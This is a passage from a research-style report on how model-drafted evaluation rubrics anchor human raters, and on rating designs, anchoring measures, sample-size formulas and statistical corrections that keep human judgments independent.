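| Seeing a model's labels changes ratings and raises the model's measured accuracy | Schroeder and colleagues; Berzak and colleagues | People |
| Reviewers' anchored corrections make a judge worse | None found | None |
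| Influencing people's preferences changes what a system learns from them | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | People |
| Changing a rubric shifts a judge's preferences and the models trained on them | *When Rubrics Backfire* | Model judges |
| A model trained this way drafts rubrics with the same bias | None found | None |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest to following human ratings into training, but their task was a simple game, and the rules they promoted came from the researchers rather than a model. No published experiment appears to have trained one model on ratings made with a model-written rubric and another on unassisted ratings of the same answers.

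## Which designs keep the human judgment independent?

A judgment is independent if a person forms it without seeing the model's output. A team has to collect it before the rater sees that output or from someone who never does, because once the model's criteria have influenced a verdict, nobody can tell from the verdict alone what the rater would have decided without them. Nine designs do this for some part of the work. Most of the experiments on these designs used AI advice or verdicts instead of rubrics, so they are indirect evidence about rubrics.

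### Judging first and seeing the rubric afterwards

In the simplest design, a rater reads the answer and records an overall verdict, which the software locks. The software then shows the model-written rubric, and the rater scores each criterion and gives a final verdict. The rubric cannot influence what the rater looks for in the first reading or how they weigh each concern in the first verdict.

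*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which aim to make people think before they accept advice, in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others decided first and could then update their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

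| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. The 27% is also the accuracy of final answers, which people gave after they could see the suggestion. A team that saves the answers people give before they see the suggestion should get accuracy closer to the 49% that people scored without AI.

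Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so raters' satisfaction is a poor guide to choosing a design. Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments of violence risk.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of judging before or after seeing an AI's assessment. In the study, 150 people read witness testimony and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI was right about two cases and wrong about the third. On the third case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

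The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify their answer. Of their 74 final answers, 32 were right, 10 agreed with the AI, and 32 were "medium". Accuracy fell from 66% to 43%, so judging first helps little if the final answer overwrites the first one. Even among people who saw the AI's assessment before judging, only 15 of 76 accepted its error outright, so the University of New Hampshire page's description of this experiment as showing blind agreement is an overstatement.

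Judging before seeing the AI's opinion seems to take little extra time. In a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI gave its opinion first and 688 seconds when the clinician did. The difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded clinicians who had not followed the instructions.

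Raters need enough time to form a view. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people used seven documents to write an essay recommending a decision. With 10 minutes, people who could use a chatbot only in the final third of the time scored 1.86 on average, compared with 3.80 for those who had it only in the first third. With 30 minutes, those who had it in the final third scored higher, 5.77 to 4.51, although that gap was not significant on its own.

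### When the first judgment becomes an anchor

People may defend a verdict once they have recorded it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. The eight radiologists who recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the AI's changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that the AI disagreed with.

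Other experts have given the AI more weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from a tissue image, saw an AI's estimate, and gave a final one. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

First judgments may have held firmly in the X-ray study but weakly in the guilt study because of how the last step was laid out. The radiologists' own diagnoses stood unless they changed them, while Agudo and colleagues' participants had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment. People may tend to keep the default answer. The reasons they see for the AI's answer probably matter too. Everett and colleagues' AI gave clinicians a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with them and why. Afterwards, scores for the final diagnosis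 and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

A rater who has just called an answer good may score the rubric's criteria generously to match. The surest remedy is to have one person give the overall verdict and another score the criteria, but then two people must read every answer.

### Listing criteria before seeing the model's

The same principle applies to writing a rubric. An expert reads the prompt, lists everything a good answer needs, and submits the list. The expert then sees the model's list and accepts or rejects each item missing from their own. Writing the first list without examples also avoids the part-list cueing that Bond and colleagues found when students saw sample objectives first.

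Results from Zhi and colleagues' 30-minute groups suggest that seeing the model's ideas late can be useful. People who got the chatbot at the end made about as many valid arguments as people who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. The number of arguments for and against differed by an average of 3.4 in their essays, compared with 4.4 in essays by people without the chatbot. Eight people who had argued only against the proposal added points in its favor that also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

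The model shouldn't receive the human's list before it drafts its own. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyze each case before considering the clinician's answers, but those answers evidently influenced it. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not.

A model can also comment on a human draft without supplying its own. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, built a tool in which people fill in a blank rubric table and a language model then critiques it against a rubric for rubrics. In an experiment with 36 people, the tool improved their rubrics more than simpler tools did, although a language model did the scoring. The critique still reflects a model's idea of a good rubric, but people see it after they have decided what matters.

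The weak point is merging the expert's list with the model's, because accepting a reasonable-looking item is easier than arguing against it. The merged list may therefore grow until the model's concerns outnumber the expert's. If the team keeps the expert's original list, it can check how much of the final rubric came from each source.

### Two writers who have not seen the answers

Two people can independently write criteria from the prompt alone and then reconcile their lists, as the annotators for RubricBench did. Neither can tailor the criteria to a favorite answer, and each can catch what the other missed. The resulting rubrics worked well, but Zhang and colleagues did not test which part of the procedure was responsible.

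When writers reconcile their lists, it is better to combine them and then ask whether each item is necessary than to keep only the criteria on both lists, though this takes longer. In Bond and colleagues' first study, business students thought of about 44% of the objectives they later recognized as relevant. If two writers each have an independent 44% chance of remembering a necessary criterion, keeping only the criteria on both lists will retain it 19% of the time (0.44²), while keeping everything on either list will retain it 69% of the time (1 − 0.56²).

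People who write criteria before seeing any answers will also miss concerns that become obvious only on reading one, a problem Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. They can try the draft on a few practice answers kept out of the final set. Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure for research papers in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*. An expert practiced on five papers that others had already scored, compared the results, and took later problems to a second expert. Scoring took about 20 minutes per paper.

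### Several models, with their disagreements in view

A team that wants model-written criteria can ask models from different developers to draft lists separately. Software then groups the matching criteria and marks those that only some models proposed. This shows an editor that one model's choice of criteria is not the only possible one, which a single polished list would hide. The process takes little human time because the models do the drafting.

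However, agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. Van der Kuil and colleagues had five models apply a checklist of 21 yes-or-no items to papers that experts had scored. On one item, the models matched the experts only about 10% of the time. Guessing would have matched about half the time, so the models must have shared a reading of the item that was nearly the opposite of the experts'. A display of disagreements among the models would have shown almost none on this item, even though the models were usually at odds with the experts.

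Comparing the models with people showed which items were unclear. Van der Kuil and colleagues rewrote those items, for example by splitting questions that asked two things at once, and agreement with the experts rose. Han and Kim's rewrites, which used only disagreements among models, did not raise agreement with experts. But van der Kuil and colleagues kept the experts' original ratings of the first set of papers, so they did not test whether the new wording would have changed the experts' answers.

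Editors could also feel more pressure to conform to several models than to one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) investigates this pressure by having people record a prediction and their confidence before they see any AI advice. For the same reason, it makes sense for editors to write their own lists before they see that three models agree.

### Evidence without verdicts

Software can find the passages and sources relevant to a criterion and leave the rater to decide whether the answer meets it, so the rater has no verdict to copy. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, the AI's reasoning and verdicts caused over-reliance, while search results and quotations caused no detectable over-reliance.

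The evidence has to be easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. Designers can probably meet that condition by putting a short quotation beside the claim it supports, rather than linking to a 60-page report.

This design mainly prevents commission errors. The software still selects what to retrieve, and a rater may assume nothing is wrong when no passage is highlighted, as mammogram readers may do when no mark appears. The design also doesn't help when the rubric omits a criterion, because the software retrieves evidence only for the criteria listed.

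### An overall judgment beside the rubric score

A team can collect a holistic judgment of each answer and compare it with the rubric score. This doesn't prevent anchoring, but it can expose criteria that are missing or badly weighted. Suppose a rater calls an answer unacceptable, then finds that it earns 85% of the points. If the rater still calls it unacceptable, the rubric may lack the criterion that mattered. If the rater now accepts it, they may have corrected a hasty judgment or shifted toward the model's priorities. Asking the rater for a one-line reason for the change helps to distinguish these two explanations.

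An overall judgment can pick up distinctions that even expert rubrics miss, as it did for the attorneys in Yang and colleagues' study. It has to come before the rubric, because a rater who gives it last can make it fit the criterion scores. Comparing the two is also uninformative if raters adjust the criterion scores to fit the overall judgment, as some of Sadler's markers did.

### A blank line for missing criteria

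The easiest addition is a line at the end of the rubric where raters can name something it left out. The fault-tree experiments suggest that this will help only a little, since even professional mechanics underused the "all other problems" branch. If most raters leave the line empty, that is therefore poor evidence that the rubric is complete.

Changing how and when a form asks raters about an answer's faults can probably improve their responses. Students in Bond and colleagues' study added far more to their lists after a warning about how much people forget than after a simple request to review them. A form could ask raters to name the answer's most serious fault before it shows them the rubric. Raters may write down trivial faults to fill the space, so someone has to read the entries. The entries also need to be able to affect the score, or an answer could pass even after a rater reports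 that it gives dangerous medical advice.

### Weights set by people

A model that drafts a rubric usually assigns the points too. A team can hide those points and have people divide 100 points among the criteria before they see any answers. Bai and colleagues' tool combines such weights with scores on a scale of levels:

overall score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / L

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, sₖ is the level the answer reached on it, and L is the number of levels. In their example, a piece of writing reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5 on criteria with weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, for a score of 56. The second criterion is creativity. If a model had given creativity 40 points and the others 20 each, the score would be 52, a small difference.

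Weights matter more when an answer is excellent in some ways and poor in others. An answer that reaches the top level on everything except creativity, where it gets a 1, scores 84 with the first set of weights and 68 with the second. Setting weights takes only a few minutes per rubric and is most worthwhile where such answers are common.

The rubric also influences the weights people assign. They should weight broad headings such as accuracy and format first, then divide each heading's points among its criteria. This is meant to limit the splitting bias found in the value-tree experiments, but no choice of weights can make up for a missing criterion.

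### A standing share of unassisted ratings

The last design sets aside a random share of answers, perhaps 10%, for people to rate without a rubric or any other machine output. These ratings provide the unassisted baseline that most of the rubric studies lack, and a team that keeps collecting them can notice if assisted ratings start to drift. The design does not protect ratings of the other 90% from anchoring. The sample has to be random because raters who choose which answers to judge without assistance will probably choose easy ones.

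Raters who work unassisted should not be the same people who use the rubrics on other days. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The bias also spread to ambiguous cases, which suggests that people had learned a new standard from the AI. Similarly, a rater who has used a model's rubrics for months could keep applying the priorities in those rubrics when rating without them.

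Raters should also be able to answer "cannot tell". In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. A form that forces a verdict would hide this effect because unsure raters would have to guess.

The University of New Hampshire page objects to unassisted rating because few people can turn a long answer and a complex standard into one reliable number. It recommends that people decide which information matters and that a model then search the answers for it. This is sensible for the main set of ratings, but it would defeat the purpose of the unassisted share. There, a team has to tolerate some noise or pay for more than one rater.

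### Does independence waste useful help?

All of these designs delay or withhold help that may be good. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing designs reduce reliance on both correct and wrong advice. This is presumably why they did not change overall accuracy in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. In Everett and colleagues' study, clinicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI's opinion came first, though their total scores did not differ significantly.

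A team can still use the model's judgment without showing it to the rater. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. Using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, the researchers calculated that this procedure would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

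Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw correct advice that contradicted them adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time.

If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

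With p = 0.75 and q = 0.70, the values used earlier for raters who copy a model, accuracy is 0.825, compared with 0.725 for raters who copied half the time. This design requires a second person on 40% of the items. In the real datasets, that share ranged from 22% to 49%.

The procedure is less suitable for catching a model's mistakes. When the AI is wrong, the final answer is right only if both people are right. If each person's accuracy on those items is p = 0.75, the procedure's accuracy is p², or 0.56. In Berger and colleagues' data, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than AI advice when the AI was wrong. A team can combine judgments this way to get accurate labels, but a team testing a model judge should compare the judge with the first person's answers before any combining.

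### A workflow for 1,000 answers

Suppose a team has 200 prompts with five answers each. Currently, a model drafts a rubric for each prompt, an editor spends 10 minutes on it, and one rater takes 6 minutes to read and score each answer. Editing takes 33.3 hours and rating takes 100 hours, for a total of 133.3 hours. All the times in this example are assumptions except one, which comes from Everett and colleagues' trial.

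In the new process, two writers who see only the prompts work separately, spending 8 minutes per prompt listing criteria and dividing 100 points among broad headings. Two models from different developers also draft lists, without receiving the writers' lists. A reviewer combines the writers' lists, decides which of the criteria proposed only by the models to keep, and divides each heading's points. This review takes 10 minutes per prompt and replaces the old editing.

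Each of five raters then scores one randomly assigned answer per prompt. A rater who saw a prompt twice would already know its rubric the second time, so the verdict given before the rubric appears would no longer be independent. The rater marks the answer "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "cannot tell", names its worst fault, and locks the response. The rubric then appears, with source quotations but no model verdicts or point values. After scoring the criteria, the rater gives a final verdict. The two verdicts add 1.5 minutes per answer, close to the 92 seconds from the clinicians' trial.

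The team sets a pass mark for the rubric score in advance. If the first verdict and the rubric score agree, the result stands. If they conflict, or the rater couldn't tell, one of two outside raters who never see any rubrics makes the final judgment. The example assumes this happens for 150 answers. Both outside raters also judge a random sample of 100 answers, mixed in with the disputed ones so they can't tell which is which. Each of their ratings takes 5 minutes.

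| Work | Who does it | What they see | What the team hides | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing criteria and weights | Two writers, separately | Prompt | Answers, models' lists, each other's lists | 53.3 |
| Merging the lists | Reviewer | Writers' lists, then the models' extra criteria | Answers | 33.3 |
| First and final verdicts | Five raters | Prompt and answer; rubric only before the final verdict | Model verdicts | 25.0 |
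| Scoring the criteria | The same five raters | Rubric and source quotations | Model verdicts, point values | 100.0 |
| Settling conflicts | One outside rater per answer | Prompt and answer | Rubric, earlier verdicts | 12.5 |
| Rating the random sample | Both outside raters | Prompt and answer | Rubric, earlier verdicts | 16.7 |

The total is 240.8 hours, 107.5 hours (81%) more than the current process. Half of the extra time goes to the two writers. If conflicts arose for 40% of answers instead of 15%, settling them would add another 20.8 hours. Complex tasks would also take longer, since the editors of the PowerPoint rubrics described earlier needed about 75 minutes per task.

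When raters name a fault that no criterion covers, the reviewer decides whether to add one, and the raters check it in all five answers to that prompt. If this happened for 20 prompts and each check took a minute, the checks would add less than two hours.

A team that can't do all of this should probably keep the locked first verdicts and the random sample. Together they take 41.7 hours, 31% more than the current process. They would give the team judgments that the rubrics had not influenced, though they would not improve the rubrics themselves.

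## How can a team measure anchoring in its own ratings?

A team that keeps a share of unassisted ratings can notice when its assisted ratings drift away from them. To learn whether the drift comes from the model's choice of criteria or from using any list at all, the team needs an experiment in which different raters judge the same answers with different rubrics. It can then use a modest number of unassisted ratings to correct its everyday averages.

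### Four groups and one set of answers

The team collects pairs of answers to the same prompts and randomly assigns each rater to one of four groups. One group has no rubric, one has human-written rubrics, and the other two have rubrics drafted by models from different developers, called A and B here. Raters stay in one group because someone who has used a rubric will remember its criteria. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment is a good template. Every condition covered the same 200 excerpts, and each annotator worked in only one condition, on about 20 excerpts.

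Raters with a rubric score the criteria first. All raters then answer the same question, "Which answer is better overall?" The instructions let raters disagree with the rubric, which Zhang and colleagues' annotators could not do.

The team should use pairs for which rubrics A and B, applied exactly, favor different answers. When the rubrics favor the same answer, the team can't separate the two models' influence. People outside the experiment should apply the rubrics to choose these pairs, since model judges may favor their own answers. The results in the table are invented.

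| Group | Share choosing the answer that rubric A favors |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 50% |
| Human-written rubric | 53% |
| Model A's rubric | 60% |
| Model B's rubric | 44% |

Model A's rubric moved choices 10 points toward the answer model A favored, and model B's rubric moved them 6 points away from it. The 16-point gap between the two groups is the clearest evidence of the drafting model's influence, provided the rubrics are about equally long. The 10-point change also includes any effect of raters judging more slowly and analytically. If the human-written rubric had also moved choices to 60%, model A's rubric might just have reminded raters of something important.

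These figures apply only to pairs where the models' rubrics conflict. If those pairs make up 30% of the team's work and choices on the rest don't change, model A's rubric shifts choices by 3 points overall.

*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) ran a simpler version with eight language models as the raters. The models placed political actors on scales, first without a rubric's definitions and then with them. Average disagreement fell from 2.43 to 2.12 points. The paper argues that greater agreement rules out a purely arbitrary push, but definitions that pushed every rater toward the same wrong position would also reduce disagreement. A team can check for this by giving two groups of raters different rubrics. If raters agree more within each group while the groups move apart, the content of the rubrics is shifting their ratings.

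### Which attributes gained weight?

A change in choices doesn't show what raters now care about. For that, people outside the experiment rate every answer on attributes such as accuracy, completeness and format. The team then fits a logistic regression for each group:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃

where each d is the first answer's score on an attribute minus the second answer's, and each b measures how strongly that difference affects choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) used this method on choices made by language models, coding low, medium and high levels of an attribute as −1, 0 and 1.

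| | Accuracy | Completeness | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient without a rubric | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Coefficient with a rubric | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Share of total without a rubric | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of total with a rubric | 50% | 32.5% | 17.5% |

In this invented example, accuracy has the same coefficient in both groups, but its share of the total has fallen. Shares are the better comparison because all the coefficients rise when raters become more consistent, even if their priorities stay the same.

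The team can also use the shares to estimate λ, the fraction of the way that raters move toward the rubric's weights. If the rubric implies a weight of 20% for accuracy, as in the earlier example, then λ = (60 − 50)/(60 − 20) = 0.25, which is above the 0.16 at which the preference flipped in that example.

A regression can predict choices well and still leave out something important. *SpeechCritic* (2026) reports that an equally weighted sum of people's judgments on five qualities of speech predicted 93.0% of their overall choices in one set of comparisons, but cautions that this doesn't prove the list is complete or that people decide by adding up the qualities. Random assignment lets the team conclude that the rubrics caused a difference in weights between groups, but it can't reveal an attribute that nobody scored.

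A simple weighted sum also does not accurately describe raters who reject any answer with one dangerous error, however good the rest is. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) offers a more flexible method that had up to 69% less error than linear regression on real evaluations. The paper also calculates the gap between each reviewer's rating and the rating implied by their own criterion scores. Large gaps would be a good place to look for missing attributes.

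### An anchoring index for rubrics

The original anchoring index divides the shift in people's estimates by the distance between two anchors. A rubric contains no comparable number, but applying it exactly to an answer produces one. The index can therefore become

rubric anchoring index = (average human score with rubric A − average human score with rubric B) / (exact score under A − exact score under B)

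The human scores are overall scores out of 100 that raters give freely, not totals calculated from the criteria. An index of 0 means the choice of rubric made no difference, and 1 means raters' scores moved as far apart as the exact scores did.

| | Exact score, A | Exact score, B | Raters with A | Raters with B | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 80 | 50 | 68 | 56 | 0.40 |
| Second answer | 40 | 70 | 52 | 61 | 0.30 |

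For each answer, the team should subtract the rating given with the lower-scoring rubric from the rating given with the higher-scoring one, and do the same for the rubrics' exact scores. The combined index is the sum of the rating differences divided by the sum of the exact-score differences, which here is (12 + 9)/(30 + 30), or 0.35. Averaging each rubric's exact scores across answers first would make the denominator zero, because both rubrics average 60. Answers with nearly equal exact scores are best left out, because they add noise and little information.

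A high index isn't necessarily bad. Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions averaged 0.49, while *Fooling with facts* (2019) found an average of 0.61 across 13,000 predictions. Many of the hints in that experiment contained past values of the quantity, so people had some reason to use them. Raters also have good reason to follow a sensible criterion.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) calculates one index for anchors presented as informative and another for anchors presented as irrelevant, then subtracts the second from the first. A team could adapt this by asking experts who don't know where the criteria came from to mark each one as necessary or needless. It would then calculate one index for answers whose exact scores differ because of necessary criteria, and another for answers whose exact scores differ because of needless ones. Values of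 0.5 and 0.1 would mean raters were selective, while 0.35 for both would mean they followed necessary and needless criteria equally.

The index describes groups. Existing measures of individual susceptibility to anchoring are too unreliable for a team to rank its raters by them.

Checking how closely raters' overall scores match their rubric scores is not a reliable substitute for comparing the groups, because the scores can diverge for reasons unrelated to anchoring. In one dataset that Huynh and colleagues reanalyzed, the same experts gave responses an overall score and answered a yes-or-no question about each requirement. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.53.

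Teams whose raters review a model judge's scores can use a related measure:

weight of advice = (final score − first score) / (judge's score − first score)

This measure applies the earlier single-anchor index to one rater, using the rater's own first score instead of the calibration group's median. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a study of cancer risk estimates in which general practitioners given AI advice averaged about 0.54 on this measure. It needs only one group, but raters may move less once they have committed to a first score.

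### Removing a criterion that matters

None of these measures shows whether raters overlook faults that the rubric leaves out. To test this, the team needs answers with known faults, because in ordinary work nobody knows which faults the raters missed. Kunar gives the same reason for using known cases in mammogram research.

The best precedent comes from Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Twenty film readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas, and 19 other readers examined the same sets without it. Half the sets contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately chose many cancers that the software had missed. After they excluded six cancers that were probably invisible, the results were:

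| Cancers | Caught with the software | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Software made no marks | 33% | 54% |
| Software marked only the wrong places | 55% | 67% |

For the unmarked cancers, the omission cost defined earlier is 21 percentage points (67% − 46%). But the researchers added the second group only after the first did unexpectedly badly, so they could not assign readers at random.

They kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in an earlier trial, so that readers would not become suspicious of the software. They also had six experienced readers judge how visible each cancer was. A team can copy both steps with rubrics by removing a criterion from perhaps only one rubric in five, and by first checking that unassisted raters catch each planted fault reasonably often.

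Suppose the fault is a dangerous drug dose. One group of raters gets the full rubric, another gets the rubric without its criterion about doses, and a third gets no rubric. Each rater gives an overall verdict and then names the answer's most serious problem, and someone who doesn't know the rater's group decides whether the rater caught the fault. If 85% catch it with the full rubric, 60% with no rubric and 45% with the incomplete one, the full rubric raises the catch rate by 25 percentage points compared with no rubric, and the incomplete one lowers it by 15.

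### Adding a criterion that should not matter

The opposite test adds a needless criterion, such as "uses a numbered list" when nothing in the prompt calls for one. The team prepares two versions of each answer, identical except for the numbering, and shows each rater only one. A random half of the raters get a rubric that includes the extra criterion. Every rater gives an overall verdict, which the team does not calculate from the criteria.

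| Share of answers accepted | Ordinary rubric | With the extra criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered version | 70% | 71% |
| Unnumbered version | 70% | 62% |

The effect in this example is 9 points, because acceptance fell by 8 points for the unnumbered versions and rose by 1 for the numbered ones. Testing only unnumbered versions could mislead the team, since a longer rubric might make raters stricter about everything. Experts should also confirm beforehand that the numbering doesn't matter.

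*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* applied the same principle to model judges. The earlier scores were random, so a judge had no good reason to follow them. The results also show why a team should record both scores and verdicts. Gemma-2-9B's average score fell by only 0.07 points out of 5, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's average score fell by 0.27 points and its acceptance rate by 4.4 percentage points. A small shift in scores changes more verdicts when many scores are close to the pass mark.

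### How many ratings does this take?

For a comparison of two groups, the usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two preference rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a move from 50% to 60%, this is 7.84 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 ratings per group.

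That figure assumes independent ratings, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much. With m ratings per rater, the team has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 ratings per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, which raises the requirement to about 750 ratings per group, or 38 raters. Four groups need 152 raters, who would produce 3,040 ratings. At six minutes each, that is 304 hours.

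Having fewer people rate more items each increases the total number of ratings needed. With 100 ratings per rater, the design effect is 5.95, and the team needs 23 raters and about 2,300 ratings per group. At this correlation, even unlimited ratings from one person give no more information than 20 independent ones (1/0.05). *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) likewise found in simulations that power drops sharply when only a few annotators supply all the judgments.

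The 0.05 is an assumption that a team can replace with an estimate from a pilot. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) fits a model with separate terms for the item and the annotator to estimate how much of the variation comes from each. Similar items can also form clusters. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) applies the design effect to groups of 48 items about the same medical question. Correlations can be far higher when a language model rates the same item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten such ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones on one benchmark, so adding simulated raters is a poor way to enlarge the sample.

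A team with a fixed budget can calculate the smallest effect it could reliably detect, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for model evaluations. With 20 raters per group and 20 ratings each, that would be a change of about 14 points, so the team could easily miss a real 10-point change. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most typical human evaluation at a major language-technology conference, with three workers and 100 items, was too small to reliably detect effects below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

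The calculation covers one main comparison, which the team should choose in advance. Testing three comparisons with a standard correction raises the requirement to about 1,000 ratings per group. The team also needs varied prompts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* collected 185,271 valid scores from only 20 texts and based its margins of error on the texts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average shift was −0.71, with a 95% interval from −1.14 to −0.25.

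### Correcting everyday averages

After the experiment, the team may want to keep using rubrics but remove the bias from its reported averages. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap, possibly biased measurements with a few trusted ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for predictions from machine-learning systems, but a team can put assisted human ratings in their place:

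corrected average = average of all assisted ratings − average of (assisted − unassisted) on the items with both

Suppose 10,000 assisted ratings average 0.78, where 1 means "acceptable" and 0 means "unacceptable". Other raters judge a random 500 of the same items without assistance, and their ratings average 0.12 lower than the assisted ratings of those items. The corrected estimate is 0.78 − 0.12, or 0.66.

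The team could also report the average of the 500 unassisted ratings, so the correction is worthwhile only if it gives a more precise answer. The approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences/n + variance of the assisted ratings/N)

where n is 500 and N is 10,000. The first term usually dominates, so precision depends on how often the two ratings of an item differ.

| Accepted only with assistance | Accepted only without assistance | Margin, 500 unassisted ratings alone | Margin, corrected average |
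|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2% | ±4.2 points | ±3.4 points |
| 18% | 6% | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |

Both rows have the same average difference of 0.12. In the first, the correction is as useful as collecting 50% more unassisted ratings. In the second, the ratings conflict so often that the correction gains nothing. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) addresses this with a version that adjusts how heavily it relies on the cheap ratings. In the second row, it would give them about half their usual weight and reduce the margin to about 3.8 points. All of these margins assume independent ratings. If 25 people supplied 20 unassisted ratings each, with the correlation used earlier, a margin of 4.2 points would become about 5.9.

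In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply prediction-powered inference to win rates, using a model judge for most items and people for a small sample. They prove that in large samples this method is more precise than an older correction from medical testing, which estimates how often the judge accepts good answers and rejects bad ones, then solves for the true rate. With the numbers in the table's second row, the older correction also gives 0.66, but with a margin of about 9 points.

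*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used prediction-powered inference to correct for mistakes by software that extracted models' final answers, and calculated a separate correction for each model and task. Teams comparing chatbots should likewise calculate a separate correction for each chatbot. Suppose chatbot X averages 0.80 and chatbot Y 0.76 with assistance, but assisted ratings are higher than unassisted ones by an average of 0.20 for X and 0.04 for Y. The corrected scores are 0.60 and 0.72, so Y is ahead. Subtracting the average difference, 0.12, from both scores would leave X ahead. The method also works for regressions, so a team could use it to correct its estimates of attribute weights. *LUCID* (2026) uses it for regressions in a study of model reasoning.

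*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains when the correction is valid. The items with both ratings have to represent the rest. If the true difference is 0.04 on easy items and 0.20 on an equal number of hard ones, a sample of only easy items would give a corrected estimate of 0.74 instead of 0.66. The team also can't use the same unassisted ratings both to improve its process and to correct its estimate. If it edited its rubrics until assisted ratings matched those 500, the difference on them would be smaller than on the other 9,500. It should collect a fresh sample of unassisted ratings after any such editing.

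The correction applies to averages, so it doesn't identify which of the 10,000 ratings are wrong and can't be used to clean training data. It also treats the unassisted ratings as the standard. The 0.66 estimates the share of answers raters would have accepted without the rubric, which may differ from the share that is actually acceptable, because unassisted raters forget criteria and miss faults. If the rubric helped raters notice a real strength in the answers, the correction would undo an improvement in the ratings.

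Planting faults in some answers can help the team decide which ratings to trust, because the correct verdict on those answers is known. If assisted raters judge 80% of them correctly and unassisted raters 70%, the team has little reason to move its averages toward the unassisted ratings. This check covers only the kinds of fault that the team planted.
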